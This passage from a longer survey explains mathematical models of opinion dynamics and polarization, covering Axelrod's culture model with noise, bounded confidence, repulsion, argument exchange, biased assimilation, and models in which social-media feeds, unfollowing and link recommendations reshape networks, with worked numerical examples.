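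Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, tested this by letting the model freeze, changing one trait of one agent at random, letting it freeze again, and repeating this. They used a 100-by-100 grid with ten features and 60 traits, enough to produce many cultures. The largest region grew, with occasional setbacks, until it covered the entire grid.

Single changes have this effect because they can remove a border between cultures much more easily than they can split a region that shares one culture. Two cultures with nothing in common stay separate only until a random change creates a match at their border. The match gives the two neighbours a 10% chance of interacting, and each trait they copy increases that chance. In a grid that already has a single culture, an agent with one altered trait still shares nine of ten features with every neighbour. Usually the altered trait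 disappears. Occasionally it spreads to everyone, which still leaves the grid with only one culture.

More frequent noise has the opposite effect, because new changes arrive before the grid has absorbed the old ones, so they accumulate and no culture can take over. Klemm and colleagues estimated that absorbing a change takes about N ln N steps in a population of N. On a 50-by-50 grid, that is about 20,000 steps, so the grid switches from one culture to many when random changes occur about once every 20,000 steps. Larger populations take longer to absorb a change, so less noise is enough to keep them diverse, and in an infinitely large population any noise would be enough. Unlike the stable regions in Axelrod's model, these cultures keep forming and dissolving.

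The researchers also removed the link between similarity and influence, so that agents copied their neighbours however different they were. With noise, the size of the largest region still depended on the noise rate and the population in the same way. The assumption Axelrod had introduced to explain diversity therefore made little difference to whether diversity survived. The type of noise did matter, because many cultures survived when each disturbance replaced all of an agent's traits at once, provided the number of possible traits was high enough.

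Bounded confidence is similarly fragile. *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2015) proves that if everyone's opinion receives a small random push each round, the groups eventually merge from any starting point, provided that no push is larger than half the threshold. The pushes make each group wander along the scale until two groups come within reach of each other and combine. Once everyone is within reach of everyone else, they all compute the same average, and the pushes can leave any two people at most one threshold apart, so the groups can't separate again. With larger pushes, the population does not stay together.

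For the two groups at 0.1 and 0.9 with a threshold of 0.3, any push of up to 0.15 is small enough. The proof guarantees that the groups will eventually merge, but not that they will merge soon. In a large group, independent pushes mostly cancel out, so the group's average moves very slowly. Separate groups could therefore last longer than any real dispute.

In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), Andreas Flache and Michael Macy proposed a fix for Axelrod's model. Agents in the original copy one neighbour at a time, so a single chance match on a trait can let influence pass between two different cultures. Flache and Macy kept the preference for similar neighbours but made influence depend on several neighbours together. An agent who picks up a foreign trait is then influenced by a group of neighbours who lack it. Diversity was much more robust than in Axelrod's model or in versions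 with only one of these two features. Flache and Macy concluded that cultural differences may persist because groups can discourage their own members from experimenting. In 2007, Centola and colleagues had instead let agents' ties change along with their culture.

### Separate groups without hostility

These models explain how people who only ever compromise can end up in separate groups. Nobody in them dislikes anyone, tries to be different or moves away from another person's view. As Axelrod pointed out, the existence of divided groups therefore does not prove that something drove them apart. Traits can also occur together in a region without being related. Each region in his model ends up with its own combination of language, religion and dress by chance, depending on who copied whom.

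The rules are worse at producing two blocs that disagree on every issue. With yes-or-no features, two neighbouring regions in Axelrod's model can stay separate only if they give opposite answers to every question. With five questions, random neighbours have only a 3% chance of disagreeing on all of them, so the population will nearly always converge. Deffuant and colleagues tried a bounded-confidence rule for lists of yes-or-no opinions, in which agents influenced each other only if they already agreed on enough subjects. Opposed lists did not emerge, and agents in different groups agreed about as often as chance would predict, unlike people in a country where one political opinion predicts the rest.

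The groups also cannot become more extreme than the people who formed them. Every new opinion under bounded confidence is an average of existing ones, so the earlier proof that averaging cannot produce opinions outside the starting range still applies. In the six-person example with a threshold of 0.3, the distance between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 1 to 0.8 and the variance from 0.167 to 0.16. The camps look sharper only because their members now agree with each other. Even when Hegselmann and Krause made agents far more open to opinions on their right than on their left, the large camp that formed near the right-hand end stayed within the range of starting opinions.

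In *How can extremism prevail?* (2002), Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues came closest to explaining radicalization. Their agents had an opinion and a degree of uncertainty, and more certain agents had more influence. Depending on the settings, a few very certain agents at the ends of the opinion scale either affected only those near them or drew in the whole population. Moderates could become extreme, but only by moving towards agents who had been extreme from the start.

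## 2003 to 2013: rules that drive groups apart

Averaging rules cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. From 2003, modellers explored three ways around this limit. In repulsion models, people move away from those they disagree with. In argument-exchange models, people who already agree give each other new reasons for their view. In models of biased assimilation, people give evidence more weight when it supports what they already think. Each mechanism can turn moderates into extremists, but they lead to different predictions about whether contact between opponents would reduce polarization.

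### Friends and enemies

In 2003, Macy, Kitts and colleagues, in *Polarization in Dynamic Networks*, simulated people whose ties could turn hostile. Each agent held a yes-or-no opinion on several issues and had a tie to every other agent, with a weight between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The weight followed how much the two agreed:

new weight = ½ × old weight + ½ × (agreements − disagreements) / number of issues

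Opinions in turn responded to the ties. A friend's yes pushed an agent towards yes, and an enemy's yes pushed it towards no. In the basic version, the agent took the side with the stronger push.

Suppose two people with a neutral tie agree on two issues out of five. The weight of their tie becomes ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 − 3)/5 = −0.1. Each feels pressure to reject the other's opinion on every issue, including the two they agree on. If one person changes both of those opinions, they disagree on all five issues. If they had agreed on three issues at the start, the weight would have been +0.1, and they would have ended up agreeing on everything.

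In a large population, this process tends to produce two hostile camps that disagree on every issue, an outcome that is rare in the previous section's models. The agents are not competing for anything and don't know that the camps exist. Universal agreement would also be stable, but a population that starts with random opinions splits into hostile camps before reaching it.

Macy and colleagues measured polarization by how sharply the network divided into groups with friendly ties inside and hostile ties between them. Unexpectedly, polarization among 100 agents fell as the number of issues rose to about five, then increased again. Five yes-or-no issues allow 32 combinations of opinions, so most combinations have several holders, who help each other resist outside pressure. Ten issues allow 1,024 combinations, so most agents have no exact ally and gradually join a coalition with others who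 only partly agree with them.

Polarization also increased when agents sometimes chose at random between two nearly balanced options. These random choices disrupted populations that had settled into several groups, and those populations then usually split into two. In Axelrod's model, by contrast, occasional random changes merged the surviving cultures into one.

### Repulsion on a continuous scale

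Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, added repulsion to the bounded-confidence approach. They drew on social judgment theory, a psychological theory from 1961, according to which people move towards positions close to their own, move away from distant ones and ignore those in between. With an acceptance threshold U and a higher rejection threshold T, the rule for person i after meeting person j is:

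- If |x_i − x_j| < U, x_i changes by μ (x_j − x_i).
- If |x_i − x_j| > T, x_i changes by μ (x_i − x_j).
- Otherwise, x_i stays the same.

They ran the model with 400 agents, opinions spread evenly from −1 to +1, and μ = 0.1:

| Acceptance threshold U | Rejection threshold T | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | Consensus near the average |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Two camps, one at each end |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | A group in the middle and one at each end |
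| 0.2 | 1.6 | Five groups: at both ends, in the middle and at about ±0.4 |

In the last case, the groups at ±0.4 survive because the far end of the scale is only 1.4 away, a distance at which they ignore other opinions. Someone at 0.7 would be 1.7 from the far end, so the extremists there would push them to the near end. Jager and Amblard interpret a narrow gap between the two thresholds as strong personal involvement in an issue. In a crisis, for example, people may either accept or reject each position they hear, which in the model leads to two extreme camps.

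Flache and Macy (2011), in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual change from attraction to repulsion. The weight of a tie is 1 minus the distance between the two opinions, again on a scale from −1 to +1. It is therefore +1 for identical opinions, 0 for opinions 1 apart and −1 for opposite extremes. A simplified version for two people and one issue is

change in x_i = 0.25 × (1 − distance) × (x_j − x_i)

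Two people at −0.4 and 0.4 are 0.8 apart, so the weight is 0.2. Each moves 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 towards the other, to −0.36 and 0.36. Two people at −0.6 and 0.6 are 1.2 apart, so the weight is −0.2. Each moves 0.25 × 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.06 away from the other, to −0.66 and 0.66.

If the same pairs keep meeting, the first pair approaches agreement, while the second moves to ±0.77 and then ±0.97. Repulsion speeds up because a larger distance increases both the weight and the difference that the weight multiplies. Attraction is strongest at a distance of 0.5, where it moves each person by about 0.06. Repulsion between people at opposite ends of the scale would move each by 0.5 if the scale extended far enough.

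The full model keeps opinions on the scale by shrinking an agent's moves as it nears the end it is moving toward. The equation in the 2011 article contained a mistake that would have trapped any agent that reached an extreme. Flache and Macy corrected the equation in *Corrigendum* (2017) and confirmed that their simulations had used the right version.

Repulsion can push opinions beyond their starting range, but only if some people already disagree strongly. If all opinions start between −0.5 and 0.5, no two differ by more than 1, so the simplified rule never repels anyone.

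### Why more contact can increase polarization

Flache and Macy used their model to study long-range ties, which connect otherwise distant parts of a network. They placed 100 agents in 20 groups of five, with ties between all members of a group and none between groups. Each agent had random opinions on two issues. The researchers then added about 29 random ties between groups and compared the results with and without repulsion.

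They measured polarization by the variance of the distances between pairs of people, which is 0 when everyone agrees and almost 1 when two equal camps stand at opposite extremes on every issue. When the rule allowed only attraction, the added ties reduced polarization from about 0.03 to 0.01. When it also allowed repulsion, the same kind of ties raised it from about 0.23 to 0.5.

In one typical run without added ties, 14 groups settled on moderate opinions, while six happened to start with enough internal disagreement to split between opposite extremes. The extremism did not spread beyond those six because the groups were isolated. In a second run with the same starting opinions but with ties between groups, about 95% of all agents became extreme.

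The simplified rule shows how a single tie to an extremist can unsettle a moderate group. An extremist at +1 has no effect on a moderate at 0, because the distance between them is 1. But the extremist pulls a moderate at 0.1 up to 0.1225 and pushes one at −0.1 down to −0.1275. Contact therefore strengthens the moderate's existing leaning, and the moderate then influences others in their group. The extremist is harder to shift, because opponents in the extremist's own group keep pushing the extremist back toward +1.

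In another experiment, the groups formed a ring, with one tie between each pair of neighbouring groups. Adding 20 ties between neighbouring groups made no discernible difference, but adding 20 between randomly chosen agents raised polarization from about 0.4 to 0.55. Neighbouring groups had already influenced each other, so new ties between them rarely brought extremists into contact with a settled moderate group.

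The result depends on distant contacts disagreeing more than close ones. When Flache and Macy made hostile ties as likely as friendly ones at the start, long-range ties no longer had a stronger effect than short-range ones. With ten issues instead of two, polarization almost disappeared, because few pairs of people then disagreed strongly on average. Lee (2025), in *Cultural and opinion dynamics in small-world "social" networks*, re-examined the model in networks segregated by race, class or ideology and found that people's infrequent use of their long-range ties mattered there, rather than the bridging itself.

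### When a moderate majority survives

Robert Axelrod, whose culture model had contained only attraction, later studied repulsion too. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, used one rule for how often people interact and another for how they react. On a scale from 0 to 1, two agents who are a distance d apart interact with probability

(1/2)^(d/E)

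where E, the exposure, is the distance at which the probability falls to a half. If they interact and d is within the tolerance T, the active agent moves a fraction R of the distance towards the other. Otherwise, it moves the same amount away. The standard settings were E = 0.1 and R = 0.25, with 100 agents whose opinions formed a bell curve around 0.5.

A tolerance of 0.25 or less led to two extreme camps, and one of 0.55 or more led to consensus. Two runs, with tolerances of 0.25 and 0.35, show how sensitive the model is. In both, most agents gathered near the centre and a small group formed at each end. At 0.35, about 90 agents stayed near the centre for the whole run. At 0.25, the central group began with about 80 agents and slowly dissolved until everyone was at one end or the other. The researchers equate the length of the run with about 70 years, assuming that each person has one chance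 to interact per day.

Extremists on one side can empty the centre by turning moderates into extremists on the other. Suppose a moderate at 0.5 meets an extremist at 0 and moves away to 0.625. A second such meeting moves the moderate to 0.781, which is 0.281 from the majority at 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.35, the majority can still pull the moderate back. If it is 0.25, the majority repels the moderate, who is now close enough to the extremists at 1 to be attracted to them.

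Two such meetings in quick succession are rare. Even when the model pairs a moderate at 0.5 with an extremist at 0, they interact only one time in 32. The size of the extreme groups matters because larger groups make repeated meetings more likely. Axelrod and colleagues also found that even a weak attraction to one's own starting position can prevent polarization. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a similar attachment prevents complete agreement.

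De Marchi (2022), in *The complexity of polarization*, argued that the main finding, that tolerance reduces polarization, follows too closely from the model's assumptions to be surprising. The model also doesn't explain why the American public is still largely centrist if intolerance leads to runaway polarization. De Marchi adds that the model would be difficult to falsify, since different settings can produce anything from centrism to two extreme camps. This is a serious problem for tests that use only the final distribution of opinion, but researchers could also test the repulsion rule directly by measuring how people respond to distant opinions. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) did this in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* and found no movement away from distant or disliked people.

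### New reasons for the same side

Doubts about the evidence for repulsion had already led Mäs and Flache to look for another mechanism in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (2013). They built on persuasive argument theory, which explains why discussion can make a like-minded group more extreme. Members mostly bring up arguments for the side they share, and some of those arguments are new to the others.

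In their model, an argument is worth +1 if it supports a position and −1 if it opposes it. Each agent remembers a fixed number of arguments, and the agent's opinion is their average. One interaction has three steps:

1. A random agent picks a partner, with a preference for people who hold similar opinions.
2. The partner passes on one of their remembered arguments, chosen at random.
3. If the argument is new to the agent, the agent remembers it and forgets the one that has gone longest without a mention.

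Suppose Dana and Eli each remember four arguments for building a bridge and two against. Both have an opinion of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, but they remember different arguments. Eli tells Dana a new argument for the bridge, and Dana forgets an old one against it. Dana now has five arguments for and one against, so Dana's opinion rises to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Averaging their opinions would have changed nothing, because they already agreed.

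The exchange could also have moved Dana to 0, if Eli had passed on a new argument against the bridge and Dana had forgotten one in favour. If every argument has the same chance of being shared or forgotten, the two outcomes are equally likely. The population splits because of later exchanges, since Dana, now at 0.67, tends to meet people who mostly know arguments in favour. Once Dana and these people know only arguments in favour, none of them can supply one that would moderate the others' opinions.

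This mechanism can divide a population that starts in complete agreement. Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 agents five arguments for and five against, drawn from 30 on each side, so that everyone had an opinion of 0. They also gave the agents a very strong preference for similar partners. After about 10,000 interactions, opinions were spread across the whole scale. After about 30,000, nearly everyone belonged to one of two roughly equal camps at −1 and +1. Under averaging or repulsion, no opinion would have changed, since everyone already agreed.

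The split depends on strong homophily, the preference for similar partners. In groups of 20, Mäs and Flache varied the strength of this preference from 0 to 8 and ran each setting 500 times. Below 3, every group reached consensus, and at 3 only one run ended in a complete split. Splits became more common as the preference increased. With weaker homophily, people meet opponents often enough to learn counterarguments, which they then spread on their own side. A longer memory also reduced polarization, because counterarguments stayed in use longer.

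Unlike the earlier rules, this one includes something like reasons for an opinion. But the arguments are only tokens with a plus or minus sign, and it is debatable whether exchanging them amounts to reasoning.

### Biased assimilation

People can also become more extreme without hearing one-sided arguments. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. Participants accepted the evidence that supported their views and examined the rest critically.

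Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added this tendency to the DeGroot rule. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and an opinion x represents a person's degree of support for the position at 1. The new opinion is

x(t+1) = (w x + x^b s) / (w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (d − s))

Here w is the weight on the person's own opinion, d is the total weight of the people they listen to, s is the part of d that supports position 1, and b is the strength of the bias. The rule multiplies support for the position by x^b and opposition by (1 − x)^b, so a person who leans towards 1 gives more weight to support.

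Suppose someone at 0.6 has a self-weight of 1 and hears evenly balanced input with a total weight of 1, so that s = 0.5.

| Bias b | Calculation | New opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) | 0.55 |
| 1 | (0.6 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.6 + 0.18) / (1 + 0.18 + 0.08) | 0.619 |

With no bias, the rule is plain averaging, and balanced input moves the person towards the middle. With a bias of 1, the same input leaves their opinion unchanged. With a bias of 2, it makes them more extreme, and if it continues, their opinion approaches 1. If someone starts at 0.4, their opinion approaches 0 instead.

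Even when only 40% of the input supports position 1, a person with a bias of 2 moves towards 1 from any opinion above 0.6. The rule can also reproduce what psychologists call group polarization. If everyone in a group starts at 0.6 with a bias of 1 and the same weights as before, one round of discussion moves them all to about 0.63.

Dandekar and colleagues also proved that homophily cannot polarize a population whose members simply average opinions. They measured disagreement as the sum, over all ties, of the squared difference of opinion multiplied by the strength of the tie. This total cannot rise when one person moves towards the average of the people they listen to, or when everyone does so at once. Homophily makes ties between the camps rarer or weaker, but those ties still pull people together.

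This measure gives a low score to two opposed camps with few ties between them, although most people would call them polarized. The conclusion still holds, because averaging in a connected population normally ends in consensus, where any measure of disagreement is zero.

To see how bias and homophily combine, the researchers studied two groups of equal size, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Let h be the number of ties people have within their own group for each tie to the other group. If nobody gives weight to their own current opinion, there are three possible outcomes:

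- If b is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes.
- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they settle at a fixed distance from each other.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), they reach consensus at 0.5.

If two groups have three times as many ties inside as across, then h = 3 and 2/(h + 1) = 0.5. With a bias of 0.6, their opinions settle at about 0.88 and 0.12. Groups that started at 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore move much further apart, even though their bias is below 1. Homophily alone doesn't polarize them, but it allows a moderate bias to do so.

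Dandekar and colleagues applied the same idea to recommendation algorithms, with red and blue books standing for opposing views. Suppose 60% of a reader's books are red. An algorithm that always recommends the book most closely linked to the reader's collection chooses a red one every time, which makes the collection more one-sided even if the reader has no bias. Another algorithm picks one of the reader's books at random and recommends the book most similar to it. About 60% of its recommendations are red, so an unbiased reader's collection stays about 60% red. If a biased reader accepts 60% of the red recommendations and 40% of the blue ones, about 69% of the new books are red.

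### Should opponents meet?

If repulsion is the main cause of polarization, bringing together people with very different views is likely to make it worse. It would be safer to start with people who differ only slightly, or to increase tolerance first. Echo chambers might even be protective, because people who avoid opposing views have fewer chances to be repelled by them, as Sobkowicz points out in *Whither Now, Opinion Modelers?* De Marchi considers advice to limit contact especially risky, citing evidence that limiting people's exposure to opposing views increases polarization.

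Models of argument exchange imply the opposite. In them, conversations among like-minded people drive opinions apart, and the counterarguments that could moderate those opinions come mainly from opponents. Contact between the camps would help most while they still have members who remember arguments for both sides.

Under biased assimilation, the effect of contact depends on the strength of the bias. In the example with a bias of 0.6, reducing h from 3 to 2 would turn lasting disagreement into consensus. With a bias of 1 or more, the groups still move to opposite extremes even if people have almost as many ties to the other group as to their own, so changing how people judge evidence would matter more than increasing contact between the groups.

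*Opinion dynamics* describes later models that combine biased assimilation with repulsion. Mäs told Waldrop that modellers need to be careful about recommending interventions, because assumptions that are false "even in small ways" can dramatically change a model's predictions.

Mäs and Flache designed an experiment to test the models' conflicting predictions about contact. They asked 96 people, in groups of eight, where to build a leisure centre on a line between two towns. Half of each group received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half received the reverse. Participants first interacted with the three people who had the same balance of arguments, then with the four who had the opposite balance. Averaging and repulsion both predict no change in the first phase, because the partners should already agree, while argument exchange predicts that the two halves can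 move apart. In the second phase, repulsion predicts growing division.

The results showed that exchanging arguments can polarize a group without any repulsion. But the researchers had given everyone who favoured the same town the same opposing argument at the start, so any new argument a participant heard in the first phase supported the town they already favoured. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a one-sided supply of arguments, but not whether conversations between like-minded people usually provide one. Repulsion was also unlikely in this experiment, because participants knew nothing about their partners' backgrounds or group memberships and had little reason to dislike them.

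## 2006 to 2026: models in which opinions and online ties change together

In most of the models so far, agents can change their opinions but cannot replace the people they listen to, even when those ties turn hostile. People on social media can do this with a click. When opinions and ties change together, a network of like-minded groups can form because connected people come to agree, because people who agree connect with each other, or both.

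### Change your mind or change your contacts

Holme and Newman's *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (2006) uses a single number, φ, to set the balance between changing ties and changing opinions. Each step starts with a random person. With probability φ, one of that person's ties moves to a random person who shares their opinion. Otherwise, the person copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Opinions are separate categories, like religions, so nobody can compromise.

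Both moves tend to remove disagreement between neighbours, and the process ends when no tie connects people who disagree. If φ is 1, nobody changes their mind, and each final group consists of the people who held its opinion at the start. If φ is 0, no tie moves, so everyone in a connected part of the network ends up with the same opinion. In a large random network with an average of four ties per person, one connected part contains about 98% of the population.

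Between these extremes, the outcome changes abruptly. Holme and Newman simulated 3,200 people with an average of four ties each and about ten people per opinion. One opinion took over a large part of the population when φ was below about 0.458, while every group stayed small when φ was above it. Near the threshold, a small increase in how often people replace contacts can therefore change the result from one dominant opinion to hundreds of separate groups. The threshold depends on the number of ties and opinions, so 0.458 is not a prediction about any real society.

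At the threshold, group sizes roughly follow a power law, with many small groups and a few very large ones. Holme and Newman point out that the sizes of religious sects follow a similar pattern, but concede that other processes could explain this.

### Unfollowing

Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, modelled a platform on which users see posts instead of each other's opinions. Each user has a screen with the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and users respond only to messages within a distance ε of their own opinion, as in bounded confidence. At each step, a random user does three things:

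1. The user moves a fraction μ of the way towards the average of the messages within ε.
2. With probability p, the user reposts one of those messages. Otherwise, they post their own opinion.
3. With probability q, the user picks a message further away than ε, unfollows whoever posted or reposted it, and follows someone else.

Suppose ε is 0.4, μ is 0.5, and a user at 0.1 sees messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. The first two average 0.35, so the user moves to 0.225. The third doesn't change the user's opinion but may lead the user to unfollow its sender.

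With 100 users, 400 ties and ε = 0.4, the population usually ended in two groups with no ties between them. To separate the effects of influence and unfollowing, the researchers turned off one at a time. Without unfollowing, opinions could still split after a long time, but the network kept its original ties. Without influence, like-minded users slowly clustered, though complete separation could take a very long time. When both processes were fairly strong, echo chambers formed about ten times faster than when either was weak.

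The way users found new accounts to follow made little difference to the final groups. Recommending people who had recently posted agreeable messages more than doubled the speed at which the groups formed, but choosing new accounts at random led to similar groups. Users can unfollow a random new contact who disagrees with them and keep searching until they follow only people they agree with, so echo chambers in this model don't require a recommendation algorithm. As in other bounded-confidence models, the groups' opinions need not be extreme.

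Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with retweets among 18,470 Twitter users before the 2010 US midterm elections. They stopped the simulation when its network was as segregated as the real one, so that match is not evidence for the model. The model would have cut every tie between the camps if it had run longer, but on Twitter some ties remained. A better check is the share of closed triangles, in which two of a user's contacts are also connected to each other. The model came close to the real figure, but a single snapshot cannot show whether users had unfollowed their opponents or never followed them.

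### A feed that hides disagreement

A platform can also change whom people hear from without anyone unfollowing anyone. In *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, Chitra and Musco (2019) kept the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, under which people always give some weight to their initial opinions, and added a "network administrator" that represents the feed algorithm. After users' opinions settle, the administrator adjusts the weights of their ties to minimize disagreement, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. Disagreement is the same weighted sum of squared differences that Dandekar and colleagues used. Opinions then settle again, and the cycle repeats. The administrator must keep each user's total amount of interaction the same and can change the network's weights only by a limited proportion.

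With this limit at 0.5, the variance of opinion rose about 700-fold in a network of 556 Reddit users and about 60-fold in one of 548 Twitter users. The Reddit increase is large partly because the users began close to complete agreement. Variance on a scale from −1 to +1 cannot exceed 1, so it must have started below about 0.0014. The researchers also had to estimate users' initial opinions by running the model backwards from opinions in their posts. On Reddit, the administrator was meant to reduce disagreement but increased it unless the limit was at least 0.7.

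A simple case explains why small changes to a feed can have such large effects. Suppose two equal camps have first opinions of +1 and −1. Each person has s ties within their camp and k ties to the other, and gives a weight of 1 to each tie and to their first opinion. By symmetry, the camps settle at z and −z, where

z = (1 + s z − k z) / (1 + s + k)

which simplifies to

z = 1 / (1 + 2k)

The number of ties inside the camp, s, doesn't affect where people settle, because people who already agree don't change each other's opinions. With five ties to the other camp, people settle at ±0.09 and seem to agree. With one, they settle at ±0.33, which makes the variance 13 times as large, and with none they return to ±1. Chitra and Musco call the near-agreement a "fragile consensus" and prove that similar results hold in random networks with two such camps.

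The feed can restore people's initial differences but cannot create new extremes under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Much of the effect also seems avoidable, since a small change to the administrator's goal greatly reduced polarization while increasing disagreement by at most 5%.

### How like-minded people can become extreme

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, proposed a rule that can turn moderates into extremists without repulsion:

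rate of change of x_i = −x_i + K × (sum over all j of A_ij(t) tanh(α x_j))

- **x_i** is person i's opinion. Its sign gives the side they take and its size gives their conviction, which has no upper limit.
- **−x_i** makes opinions fade towards 0 when people hear from nobody.
- **A_ij(t)** is 1 if person i hears from person j at time t, and 0 otherwise.
- **tanh(α x_j)** is the push from person j. It has the same sign as j's opinion and grows with j's conviction, but it levels off at +1 or −1.
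- **α** represents how controversial the topic is. When it is high, even people with mild opinions push almost as hard as extremists.
- **K** is the overall strength of social influence.

Under the averaging rules, two people who both hold an opinion of +1 have no effect on each other. In this model, each gives the other a positive push, and pushes from several people add up. If the total push is stronger than the rate at which opinions fade, they all become more extreme.

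To find out when an opinion can last, suppose that everyone holds the same opinion x and meets others at random. Let c be K times the average number of people someone hears from at once, and write a for α. The rate of change is then −x + c tanh(ax), so opinions stop changing when

x = c tanh(ax)

A neutral opinion, x = 0, always satisfies this equation. For any positive x, tanh(ax) is smaller than ax, so if ca is at most 1, the push is weaker than the fading and opinions return to 0. If ca is greater than 1, a small opinion grows, because tanh(ax) is close to ax near zero and the push is about ca times as strong as the fading. The same holds for negative opinions with the signs reversed.

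With c = 2 and a = 1, the two forces balance near 1.9:

| Opinion x | Fading | Push, 2 tanh(x) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.199 | +0.099 |
| 1 | −1 | +1.523 | +0.523 |
| 1.9 | −1.9 | +1.912 | +0.012 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.990 | −1.010 |

Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with opinions evenly spaced from −1 to +1. Most people were rarely active, but a few were active most of the time. Each active person contacted and influenced ten others, who influenced them in return half the time. With K = 3, these settings make c about 1.8, so the critical value of α is about 0.54. When α was 0.05, everyone became neutral. When α was 3, opinions moved far beyond the starting range.

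Without homophily, the whole population ended up on the same side, but it split into two camps when people preferred contacts with similar opinions. The chance of contacting someone was proportional to 1 / distance^β, where distance is the difference between two people's opinions. With β = 3, a person 1 away was eight times as likely to be contacted as a person 2 away.

A small change to the equation shows what homophily contributes. Suppose two camps stand at x and −x, and a share h of what people hear comes from their own camp. The pushes from the two camps partly cancel, leaving

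x = c (2h − 1) tanh(ax)

With c = 2 and a = 1, opposed camps can last only if h is above 75%. When h is 90%, they can settle near +1.4 and −1.4, which is less extreme than the 1.9 reached when everyone takes the same side. Reinforcement makes people's opinions extreme, while homophily keeps the larger or stronger camp from absorbing the other.

In the full model, this protection is temporary. One side eventually wins over the other, but the average time this takes grows at least exponentially with β. With strong homophily, the camps last longer than any feasible simulation.

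Baumann and colleagues compared their results with Twitter debates about abortion, gun control and Obamacare, estimating users' opinions from the news sites they linked to. In both the model and the data, opinions had two peaks, users tended to follow people with similar views, and more active users were more extreme. In the model, active people become extreme because they get more feedback. But extreme opinions may instead lead people to post more, and data covering about a week cannot show which comes first. *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) describes the comparison as a validation and uses the model to test an intervention for platforms, but an intervention's effect depends on what causes polarization, and the comparison does not establish that.

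### Recommending friends of friends

Platforms often suggest contacts who already share friends with the user. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that such suggestions can lead to polarization even when they aren't based on opinions. Favouring people with many shared contacts creates close-knit groups with little outside influence, so opposing opinions can survive. The researchers call these groups "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody is trying to avoid disagreement.

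Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extended this model to recommendations that also use similarity of opinion. In each round, every user accepts one recommended contact and drops an existing one at random. Opinions then follow a version of Baumann and colleagues' rule:

x_i(t+1) = 0.99 x_i(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3 x_j) over i's contacts)

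If everyone holds the same opinion x, opinions stop changing when x = c tanh(ax). A non-neutral opinion can last if ca is greater than 1, and here it is 3 because c = 10 and a = 0.3. In a connected network with fixed ties, everyone ends up on the same side, so any second camp must come from the changing ties.

When recommendations depended strongly on similarity of opinion, the network split into two groups of about equal size. When they depended strongly on shared contacts, it broke into a large majority and many small opposing groups. Combining a strong dependence on similarity of opinion with a weak dependence on shared contacts kept the two sides connected and produced the most moderate mixed population. Recommending friends of friends can therefore divide a network or help hold it together, depending on how much weight the algorithm gives to shared contacts and what else it uses.

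Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, tested friend-of-friend ties in a model similar to Holme and Newman's, with 100 people split evenly between two opinions. Frequent rewiring produced two large groups when people could connect to anyone who agreed with them, but many small groups and isolated people when they could connect only to like-minded contacts of their contacts. In networks that began with tight local clusters, the most common group contained about 8% of the population. Two groups with no tie between them have no contacts in common, so friend-of-friend ties can never reunite them, even if they agree.

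### Partisan identity instead of extreme opinions

The models described so far treat polarization as a matter of opinions. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, doubt that this fits recent politics. They cite surveys in which most voters' positions remain moderate while dislike between parties grows, and studies in which social media users often encounter opponents. Agents in their model therefore have no opinions. Each agent has one of four fixed identities, and only the strength of that identity, w, changes.

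The 200 agents live on a ring, and each interacts with eight others. Some are local neighbours, who may have any identity. The rest are "global" contacts, who can live anywhere but always share the agent's identity. Meeting someone with the same identity gives agent i a reward of w_i w_j, and meeting someone with a different identity gives a penalty of the same size. The agent's identity strengthens if the total is positive and weakens if it is negative. A larger share of global contacts represents technology that makes it easier to find similar people.

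At first, all identities are equally weak. A random neighbour shares the agent's identity with probability 1/4, so each neighbour contributes (1/4 − 3/4) w² = −w²/2 on average, while each global contact contributes +w². With two global contacts and six neighbours, the expected total is 2w² − 3w² = −w². With three global contacts and five neighbours, it is 3w² − 2.5w² = +0.5w², and identities can begin to strengthen.

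In a run with three global contacts, one identity reached nearly full strength and the other three stayed weak. This happens because a strong identity also increases the penalties for everyone else who encounters it. With more global contacts, more identities could become strong together, and with eight contacts, all four did.

Törnberg and colleagues then increased the number of global contacts from zero to eight and reduced it again. Identities weakened only after global contacts fell far below the numbers at which they had strengthened, and one identity remained strong even when all contacts were local again. If society works this way, restoring older patterns of contact would not be enough to undo affective polarization. However, this result began to break down when the researchers cut the rate of agents' random moves from 2% to 0.5%.

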